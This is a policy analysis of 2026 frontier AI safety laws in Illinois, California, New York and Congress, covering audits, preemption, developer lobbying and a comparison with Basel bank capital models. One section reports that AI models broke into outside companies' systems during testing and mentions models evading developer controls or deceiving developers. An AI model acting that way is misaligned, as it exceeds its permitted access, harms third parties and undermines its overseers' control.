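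The trade association TechNet objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work. Both had a point, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes expertise but little discretion, while judging internal controls or checking a framework written in general terms takes more discretion. California's abandoned audit would also have examined whether a protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell if the company had complied. The Senate's list of what an Illinois report must contain doesn't include that check, so a developer can make its audit easier by promising less.

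Like California's abandoned audits, these audits check only whether a company meets its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*) that a company could do everything in its framework, and an auditor could confirm it, while the model was "still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wanted, as a next step, outsiders to judge the risk itself.

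CBS News reported that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. It did not say who prompted which change. In 2024 Anthropic had worried that auditors working to vague rules would bring back prescriptive enforcement, and the more precise definition of the audit partly addresses that worry. The legislature also moved the main start date from 2027 to 2028.

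Illinois also accepted a narrow form of deemed compliance. A developer may follow a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least as strict. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also breaks Illinois law. This avoids duplication but keeps the state's power to punish, which SB 3444 would have given up. The act has no similar provision for the EU Code.

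Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market but only about 20% of the population. A developer is unlikely to write a different safety framework for each state, so the strictest rules will probably affect its work everywhere. The Illinois act makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so cities there cannot set their own rules.

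### OpenAI asks California to cover models in training

In July 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems during testing, and Politico reported that the break-ins did not trigger California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to frontier models during training and evaluation.

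It wanted developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to keep a model from getting around its developer's controls.

This would have closed a gap in SB 53, which counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's definition required neither. A duty to monitor is also more prescriptive than anything in SB 53. But the definition was narrow. It covered a break-in like July's, but not an outsider stealing a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer without attacking anyone else.

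OpenAI had its own reasons to want the change. It said its stronger security had required "substantial engineering work" and caused great cost and delay (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A legal duty would make rivals bear similar costs. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI could advertise how capable its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down.

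Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, argued that the extra staff and monitoring would give established companies a "moat" against smaller ones. OpenAI had warned in its August 2025 letter to Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

The objection is weaker for SB 53 than for regulation in general. The law's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, and the smallest start-ups do not train models with more than 10^26 operations. Kimura's argument depends on the new duties eventually reaching more companies, for example if California applied them to every frontier developer regardless of revenue. Otherwise the cost would fall mainly on OpenAI's large competitors. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.

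A Google DeepMind employee gave Business Insider a strong argument for a legal duty, saying that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down by choice. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked. Anthropic had made much the same argument for SB 53 in 2025.

Nathan Calvin, a supporter of SB 1047, welcomed the request. He wrote that policymakers still found it novel that a model could be dangerous before release, so it helped to hear this from OpenAI. He found the company's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny" given how it had behaved in 2025. The Next Web and Quiroz-Gutierrez both write that OpenAI had fought that law. The public record shows milder opposition. OpenAI asked to be treated as compliant and did not register as an opponent, but it supported the law only after Newsom had signed it.

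The request came in the last days of the California legislature's session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes through in time. On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four other California bills that were already waiting for the governor. None of the four, as described in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, would require developers to monitor models in training. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its own models in training if the amendment failed, according to The Next Web.

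### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI calls its support for state laws "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane describes this as states aligning on common safeguards, which Congress then turns into a national standard. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed building the national framework on what state laws already had in common. It also proposed making CAISI, the federal body that already tested OpenAI's models, the main federal institution for frontier safety, and preparing the rest of government for the risks.

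Calvin said this seemed "kinda like normal federalism" to him. Americans have long described the states as places to try out policies that Congress may later adopt. Under that approach, states pass different laws and Congress can compare the results, but OpenAI wants them to pass compatible laws from the start. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" by advancing aligned frameworks.

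This was still a considerable change for OpenAI, which had insisted on federal rules alone in 2024. By 2026 it supported laws that state attorneys general could enforce against it, though Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act had made those laws easier to accept.

The same convergence weakens the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of the bills did not become law, and the three enacted frontier safety laws have most of their text in common. CCIA also estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That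 estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws generally, so it is of little use for judging the cost of complying with three similar safety laws.

### Outside assessors and "regulatory markets"

Two of the four California bills OpenAI endorsed in September dealt with outside checks on developers. SB 813 concerned independent assessments of AI safety, and AB 1405 set standards for AI auditors. The other two covered children's use of companion chatbots and screening against biological threats. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) says SB 813 "mandates" assessments, while the Washington Examiner says it would create a framework for them. A framework could let the state license assessors without requiring anyone to hire one.

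TechNet objected in Illinois that auditors would work without standards or certification. AB 1405 partly addresses that objection, because state rules for auditors start to supply both.

Anthropic had already raised the idea behind such bills in its August 2024 letter, which suggested private regulators as one way to strengthen a flexible law and cited a paper on "regulatory markets". Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the proposal. Under it, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy supervision from one of these regulators, which compete to find better methods. The government can withdraw the licence of a regulator that fails.

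A regulatory market would let the methods change quickly while a public authority set the goal. But companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, and the government would need enough knowledge to notice. SB 813 and AB 1405 would supply some parts of such a market: independent assessors and rules about who may act as one. Illinois already requires developers to be audited, but each developer sets the standard that its auditor applies, whereas in a regulatory market the government would set it. A law could therefore require audits and license auditors but still leave the most important decision, which standard to meet, to the company.

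Anthropic wrote in the same letter that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, a period that began in August 2026. Its positions that year moved only a limited way in that direction. It supported yearly audits, helped define them, and said "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models grew more powerful. It also accepted penalties for breaking a framework before any harm had occurred, which it had wanted to restrict in 2024. None of these positions would set what a framework must contain or how dangerous a model may be. Audits were on Anthropic's 2024 list of adaptive methods, so supporting them does not mean that it thinks best practice has settled. OpenAI's request for compulsory monitoring was more prescriptive than Anthropic's proposals, although Anthropic had raised the possibility of such rules.

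### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Until 2026, most federal efforts to override state AI laws proposed little to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard".

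On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered states and safety groups substantial federal duties for developers in exchange for preempting state laws. As in the state laws, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework covering much the same risks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. CAISI would become a permanent body with $300 million over three years.

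Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, which is 73% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million but less than 1% for one that makes $50 billion. A large developer might still find it cheaper to pay than to delay a release, but the daily rate makes paying much harder to justify than it is under California's single penalty of up to $1 million.

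In return, Congress would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate the models' use and deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. The federal transparency and auditing duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

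*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Critics of its preemption clause included Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. The conservative Republican Chip Roy also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

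That week, Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would argue against requiring government approval before a model's release and ask for more money for federal testing. Together, these requests would let federal experts learn what a model can do but leave the release decision to the company.

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into eleven bills, partly because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight committees. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers that train models above 10^26 operations to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a frontier model's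 development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). None of the three state laws includes this power.

The bill narrowed the preemption clause. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists what states would keep, including laws of general application, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and their own purchasing terms. The effect on existing frontier laws depends heavily on what "new" means. If it means obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, then SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would largely survive, and California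 could not make the change OpenAI had just requested.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that replaces this clause with floor preemption, under which more protective state laws would stand. Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

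| Version | State rules that would give way | Outside checks on developers |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Any law specifically regulating how companies develop models, for three years | Licensed auditors every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New substantive obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Review by independent verification organisations |
| Trahan's outline, November | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Adds audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build new models, according to Politico |

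Wisor's next step would require auditors to judge whether a framework is strong enough. The June draft would have blocked Illinois from adopting this requirement for three years, and the July bill would probably have blocked it as a new audit obligation. The November outline would allow it.

It would be harder to tell which law was stricter if federal law required a compliance audit every six months and Illinois required a yearly audit that also judged the content. Somebody would have to decide which one protected the public more, and Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who that would be. Courts usually settle such disputes, which can take years.

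A federal floor would still give companies a common minimum, but states could go beyond it, so companies would not get the single rulebook that CCIA wants. Whether it would suit OpenAI depends on what the company means by reverse federalism. A floor would suit it if the aim is a strong national standard, which states could keep improving on, but not if the aim is for state laws to give way once Congress has acted.

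### What the developers asked Congress for

OpenAI made its largest request on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national requirements and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. "The prospect of AI-accelerated AI development demands more than voluntary commitments," he wrote, as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). He wanted the rules to be "capability-based", so that a company's duties would depend on what its models can do.

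The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before deployment. Such a gate need not contradict what Altman argued in June, because a law can require testing before release without giving the government a veto over the result. The strength of the gate then depends on who sets the pass mark, a question that also arises with safety frameworks. Lehane had also told the Guardian that a national law should include a mechanism for pausing development.

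Nair objects that OpenAI wanted national rules to cover only the top laboratories, exempting start-ups and open-weight models, and that this would protect incumbents. But exempting start-ups would spare them the compliance costs that are supposed to keep them out of the market. Exempting open-weight models is more questionable for safety, because a capable model is harder to control once anyone can download it.

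Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws. He did not think they could complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". OpenAI's president also backed the super PAC Leading the Future, so the company's public requests had changed more clearly than its leaders' political spending. The Star reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave both a reason to reassure investors after the summer's incidents.

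Anthropic put less emphasis on a single standard. When the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, hoped that other states and the federal government would "build on" the law. That fits better with a federal law that sets minimum requirements than with one that prevents states from going further, though it is not an endorsement of Trahan's text. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. This leaves preemption and any limit on how dangerous a model may be as the harder subjects.

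On 29 September, the Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. OpenAI signed it twenty days after calling voluntary commitments insufficient. That is not a contradiction, since a company can accept a weak commitment while it waits for a strong law. But opponents of a law can now cite an accord that already includes auditors.

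### After the midterm elections

The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues put the margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. The winners included Scott Wiener, who now wants federal safety requirements with fines and independently verified standards.

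Other proposals now make the FRONTIER Act look moderate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Developers who found the FRONTIER Act's duties heavy in July may come to see it as the safest bill available.

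Passing any of these bills requires Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump's administration has asked for light national rules and has spent a year trying to stop states from making their own, so a law that preserved stricter state rules would conflict with both aims.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the pieces of the package could reach the floor as one bill in December. By the end of November, Trahan had still not released the full text of her version.

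## Which requests became law, and how much lobbying explains

SB 53 met more of the developers' requests than any other text they lobbied over. The table compares eight of their main requests with four texts. It includes SB 1047 as the legislature passed it, before Governor Newsom's veto, because that version shows what California's legislators were willing to vote for.

| Request | Who asked | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU Code |
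|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide what their frameworks contain | Anthropic, 2024 | Refused: "reasonable care" and detailed tests | Largely granted: ten topics, no standard | Largely granted: the same ten topics, in detail | Partly: own thresholds, but fixed risks and procedures |
| No new agency | Anthropic, 2024 | Partly: Division dropped, new board kept | Granted | Refused: new office | Refused: AI Office supervises |
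| No penalty before harm, except for dishonesty | Anthropic, 2024 | Largely granted, but court orders possible | Refused: up to $1 million | Refused: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Refused: fines under the AI Act |
| Liability if a weak framework contributes to a catastrophe | Anthropic, 2024 | Largely granted | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| More time to report incidents | Anthropic, 2024 (15 days) | Refused: 72 hours | Granted: 15 days | Refused: 72 hours | Partly: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
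| No compulsory audits | Nobody on record in California or New York; TechNet objected to audits in Illinois | Refused: yearly audits | Granted | Granted | Refused: outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Deemed compliance | OpenAI, 2025 | Not yet requested | Partly: equivalent federal rules on incident reports | Partly: as in California | Does not arise |
| Federal preemption of state law | OpenAI and trade associations | Only Congress can grant it | Only Congress can grant it, but the act overrides city and county rules | Only Congress can grant it | Does not arise |

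OpenAI's request for deemed compliance became law only as a narrow rule about reporting. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that New York copied California's version. In both states, a developer that breaks the approved federal rule on incident reports also breaks state law.

Anthropic's July 2024 letter also contained smaller requests. The legislature refused at least five of the letter's requests in 2024, and all five turned up in SB 53 a year later:

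- no identity checks on cloud customers
- 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours
- whistleblower protection for direct employees only, not contractors
- no open-ended clause covering "other grave harms" of similar severity
- an exemption for American military and intelligence operations (SB 53 exempts all lawful activity of the federal government).

Senator Wiener wrote both bills, so he knew these objections when he started on SB 53. A request can therefore influence a law long after a legislature has rejected it. The contractors are an exception. Legislators dropped them from SB 53 only in September 2025, among cuts that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributes to opposition concerns.

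### The missing half of Anthropic's bargain

Anthropic had offered to accept liability for weak frameworks in exchange for the freedom to write its own, so that companies would have "skin in the game". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed, included much of this liability. It allowed courts to weigh a framework's quality, let the Attorney General seek damages, including punitive damages, and voided any contract that shifted this liability to the developer's customers.

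SB 53 contains none of this. In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it created no duty of care. The act leaves existing rights and remedies alone, so an injured person could still sue for negligence. The published framework might help show what the developer knew about the danger. But the victim would have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty, and no statute would make the quality of the framework relevant.

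New York moved further from Anthropic's proposal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the amended RAISE Act states that private individuals cannot sue under it, and confirms that a large developer may argue that someone else caused the harm. Anthropic had wanted a developer to share liability even if a user of its model had partly caused the catastrophe.

Suppose an attack causes $1 billion of damage and a court finds the developer 20% responsible because of a defect in its framework. Under a liability rule, the developer would owe $200 million. Under SB 53 it would owe up to $1 million for each breach of its framework, and nothing if it had followed the framework, unless the victims won an ordinary negligence case.

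No public document shows a developer asking California to leave liability out of SB 53. The framework requirements did not include liability when they were added to the bill in July 2025, so opponents had nothing to delete, and Anthropic did not ask to restore it in its letter of support. OpenAI later backed the opposite bargain in Illinois, SB 3444.

### A vague framework under each set of rules

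A hypothetical case makes the differences between these texts easier to see. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue has spent $150 million on computing power to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations. It offers the model in California, New York and the EU and has signed the EU Code. Each set of rules would cover it.

In its framework, a company promises stronger safeguards once a model gives "substantial help" to someone making a biological weapon. The framework does not define substantial help or specify a test score. The company tests its model as promised, decides that the help is not substantial, and releases the model. The company has made no false statements, and nobody has come to harm.

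Under the July 2024 version of SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had a good case, because a developer had to state which test results would be good enough and this developer had not. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power, or $15 million. The version that passed still required a protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. But without harm or an imminent risk, the Attorney General could only have asked a court to order the company to fix the document.

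Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could not have acted, because the company was free to decide what its framework contained and had been honest about it. The vague threshold would have mattered only if a catastrophe followed.

SB 53 gives the Attorney General a weak argument against a company that leaves a threshold undefined. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing its thresholds, and the Attorney General could claim that a document with an undefined threshold does not comply. The company could answer that its approach is to use expert judgement, and could cite the Assembly committee's statement that the bill prescribed no particular standards. Even if the state won, the penalty could not exceed $1 million, and the act's enforcement section does not provide for an order to write a better threshold.

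In New York, the June 2025 text would have let the Attorney General challenge the threshold directly and seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million. The amended act is only slightly stricter than SB 53. It requires detail, which makes a vague threshold harder to defend, and the new office could make a rule requiring more information about thresholds.

The EU has the most power over this company, because the Code requires the company to justify its threshold. If the AI Office found the justification inadequate, the Commission could fine the company or order it to reduce the risk. The maximum fine would be €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, which for this company is $18 million.

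Now suppose the company has a clear threshold instead. Its model crosses the threshold, and the company releases the model without the safeguards it promised. Again nobody is harmed.

| Rules | Vague threshold, followed | Clear threshold, safeguards skipped |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Penalty up to $15 million | Penalty up to $15 million |
| SB 1047 as passed | Court order | Court order, and a penalty up to $15 million if the release creates an imminent risk |
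| Anthropic's proposal | Nothing | Nothing under its summary; a lawsuit under its detailed list of changes |
| SB 53 | Penalty up to $1 million, if a court finds the document inadequate | Penalty up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Penalty up to $10 million and an injunction | Penalty up to $10 million and an injunction |
| RAISE Act as amended | Penalty up to $1 million, on a slightly stronger argument than in California | Penalty up to $1 million |
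| EU Code and AI Act | Order to reduce the risk, and a fine up to €15 million or $18 million | The same |

Breaking a clear promise is the easiest violation to prove under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The company would be safer with its vague threshold, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act on "substantial help".

### What a match between a request and a text can prove

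A legislature may do what a company asked for other reasons. On 5 April, more than three months before Anthropic's letter, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, objected to SB 1047's perjury clause and to the deletion of models. It also complained that nobody could be as certain about safety as the bill required. By the end of August, the legislature had removed the perjury clause, stopped naming deletion as a remedy and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Anthropic, the Chamber or both may have influenced these changes.

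Lobbying records are of limited help in explaining which requests became law. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report every quarter what they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but not what they asked for or how much they spent on each bill. The committee's list of positions on SB 53 names supporters and opponents but contains no spending figures.

That list has more than 50 supporters and only nine groups that opposed the bill or wanted amendments, yet legislators narrowed the bill in the thirteen ways the committee lists. Either the nine had more influence than the supporters, or others who never registered a position, perhaps including Google, Meta and OpenAI, influenced the changes.

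New York's records contain more about money, including the American Innovators Network's contracts with lobbying firms, but the money does not measure influence. The network failed to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature, and the governor then removed the provisions that companies most disliked. Her own talks with companies would not appear in the network's contracts.

In Europe, the clearest record of what companies asked for came from confidential papers that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reviewed, not from official disclosure.

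### Other causes

The advice of Newsom's expert group explains much of SB 53, since the law follows it on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers. The group also advised legislators to concentrate on the risk that AI adds to existing technology, which fits the exemption for information publicly available elsewhere. The committee counts that exemption as a concession to opponents.

The report cannot explain most of the other cuts. Removing the audits and raising the revenue threshold both went against the group's advice. The group also wanted the state to be able to change both the thresholds and the measures behind them, but legislators only let it recommend changes each year. Industry opposition explains these decisions better than expert advice does, and it is the explanation the committee gave.

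Trade associations that wanted no law, or a much weaker one, may have helped Anthropic by making its requests look moderate. Legislators refused several of the associations' own requests, including time to fix a breach and a test based on a model's risk, so the list of cuts alone overstates the associations' power.

Federal threats against state AI laws explain the changes to New York's bill better than the cuts to California's SB 53. The US Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws two months before the September cuts to SB 53, but Governor Hochul sent legislators her changes the week President Trump announced his order against state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the order also restricts some federal funding for states that enforce certain AI laws, which gave her more reason to copy California. But the order did not stop Illinois from requiring audits in July 2026.

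Hochul's stated reason for her rewrite, a complaint about specificity that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, could explain why she replaced a general standard with ten topics, but not why she cut the maximum penalties. The companies' request for a bill closer to California's explains both changes.

However, legislators often voted for stricter rules than the ones that became law. California's legislature passed a release ban and yearly audits in 2024, New York's passed a release ban in 2025, and Illinois' passed yearly audits in 2026. Governors stopped the California and New York measures, but the Illinois audits, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported, became law. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that large developers' support or opposition influences governors more than legislatures.

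Companies also influenced these laws by publishing safety frameworks before the laws were passed. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would "formalize practices" it and other developers already followed. A legislator looking for a duty that companies could meet quickly would probably have required such frameworks even if no company had lobbied in 2025.

The 2024 veto is the hardest cause to assess. It gave Wiener a reason to write a milder bill whatever the companies told him, since he needed Newsom's signature. But SB 53 does little to address Newsom's objections that the vetoed bill targeted the largest models and ignored how people use them. It still uses computing power to decide which models it covers, reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, and applies whether a hospital or a recipe website uses the model. It drops the vetoed bill's release ban,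 standard of care and new board, changes that match the developers' complaints more closely than the governor's.

How much of the outcome lobbying explains therefore depends on why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If company pressure persuaded him, lobbying accounts for most of the difference between that bill and the state laws that followed. If he would have vetoed it anyway, lobbying accounts mainly for the September 2025 cuts to SB 53 and part of Hochul's rewrite. The public evidence of lobbying's influence is much stronger for those later changes than for the veto.

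## Adaptive rules and risk-sensitive rules compared

A company can lobby for a rule out of self-interest and still be right about it. Banks and AI developers both argued, from four similar premises, that the people who run a risky business should decide more of the details of its rules. The banks' version has been tested for longer, because they have used their own models for market risk since the late 1990s and for credit risk since 2007.

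| Premise | Banks' argument | Developers' argument |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rules misfire | A flat 8% charge treats a safe company like one close to bankruptcy | Fixed tests and safeguards could lock in poor practice |
| Firms know their own risks best | A bank's ratings and models measure its loans better than a regulator's categories | Developers are better placed than most others to work out what prevents harm |
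| Practice moves faster than rules | The standard method of 1993 ignored techniques that banks already used | Ways of reducing risk change too quickly to fix in law |
| Uneven rules harm competition | Banks in different countries need a common standard | A patchwork of state laws burdens American companies while Chinese rivals ignore it |

Anthropic made the first three arguments most fully for the developers, and OpenAI the fourth.

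### Uniform rules misfire

The banks had better evidence for this premise. Some had already sold or avoided safe loans because of the flat charge, and supervisors agreed that this was a problem. Ratings from outside agencies would not have solved it, because agencies had rated only 0.1% of the borrowers in the German loan records studied in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

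The banks were right that the flat rule was bad, but their argument didn't establish that each bank's own estimates were the best replacement. Banks estimate a company's chance of default mostly from its accounts, so supervisors could in principle have applied one common model to the same accounts.

Developers had weaker evidence than the banks because they were objecting to rules that did not exist yet. Their best example is SB 1047's requirement that a developer name its tests before training, which Anthropic called impractical and the legislature then changed. The few frontier developers also work in similar ways, so the main problem with a uniform rule would be that it goes out of date. Much of the developers' first premise therefore depends on their third.

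### Firms know their own risks best: the banks

In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of a study in which banks measured the same risks. For credit risk, 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions received a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported its estimated probability of default for every listed borrower to which it had exposure, and banks on the advanced approach also reported their estimates of loss. Because the borrowers were the same, nearly all the differences between the banks' estimates came from the methods of banks and their supervisors.

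The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) found that the banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. To show how the differences affected capital ratios, the Committee assumed that every bank reported capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If the bank with the lowest risk estimates had used the median bank's figures for governments, banks and companies, its ratio would have dropped to 7.8%, below the accord's 8% minimum. The same change would have raised the most cautious bank's ratio to 11.8%.

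Twenty-two of the 32 banks were within one percentage point of 10%. Eight of the ten outliers had been more cautious than the median, so the results do not suggest that a few banks cheated while the rest were honest. The Committee also estimated that up to three quarters of the overall variation in banks' credit risk weights reflected real differences in what they held. But the exercise measured only how much the banks disagreed, so it would not have revealed an error they all made, such as underestimating a borrower's risk by the same amount.

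Banks' risk weights varied most for the types of borrower that default least often. The Committee measured how far each bank's typical risk weight was from the median, and the standard deviation of that gap was 22% for companies, 43% for banks and 110% for governments. The figure for governments is high partly because their risk weights can be tiny, so a small difference becomes a large percentage. But supervisors who visited 12 of the banks found that scarce data was also a problem. Several banks had applied default records from medium-sized companies to very large ones. Many relied on expert judgement, which raised some estimates and lowered others. Two had used data that left out the global financial crisis, and their supervisors had already told them to rebuild the models.

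The Committee ran a similar test on trading. In the first round, with 15 banks, the multipliers that supervisors applied to the banks' results accounted for about a quarter of the variation on a diversified portfolio, according to the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013). A second round in June 2013 gave 17 banks more complex positions. The capital requirement for the broadest portfolio ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, and the range was the same when the Committee set every multiplier to the minimum of 3, according to its second report on trading, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). Giving the banks common assumptions, such as how many years of price data to use, removed only about a third of the variation in their value-at-risk figures. The Committee had already seen banks' models disagree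 about a single trading book before it accepted them in 1996.

The banks accepted part of the criticism. In 2014 a task force of their association, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), reviewed modelling practices. *Risk modelling* reports that the task force found the differences too large, but concluded that some reflected real differences in banks' portfolios and risk management. When the Committee proposed limits on internal models in 2016, the IIF (2016) replied that it fully supported the goal of reducing variation.

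The banks were rating identical portfolios, so differences between portfolios cannot explain the Committee's results. Differences in risk management can explain some of them, since a bank that is good at recovering money from failed borrowers should expect to lose less. This justifies different estimates of loss after a default, but it is a much weaker reason for different estimates of how likely the same company is to default. The Committee thought some variety in methods was useful, because banks that all model risk in the same way may all react to a shock in the same way.

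### Were the banks' estimates too low?

Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared the estimates with later defaults to find out whether they were wrong, and in which direction. They used the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million. The data covered 1,603 banks, of which 45 adopted internal ratings after 2007. Supervisors approved those banks' models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, so for a while the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. It had to estimate default probabilities for both.

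Some companies had borrowed from two banks, one whose estimate of the company's chance of default set its capital requirement and one whose estimate did not. For the same company in the same year, the first bank's estimate was 22% to 29% lower. If the second bank put the chance of default at 0.4%, the first would typically have put it at about 0.3%. For a company with the median estimate, this reduced the capital requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also made a rough calculation for all loans under internal ratings. If actual default rates had replaced the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

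An unexpected recession doesn't explain the gap between the two banks, because both faced the same recession and the same borrower. Ignorance is not a good explanation either. Banks charged higher interest on loans under internal ratings than on their other loans, so they seem to have known that these loans were not safer. The understatement was also largest where a low estimate saved the most capital:

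- on companies with a low chance of default, where a small cut in the estimate cuts capital most
- at banks that were short of capital
- at banks for which lending made up a large part of the business.

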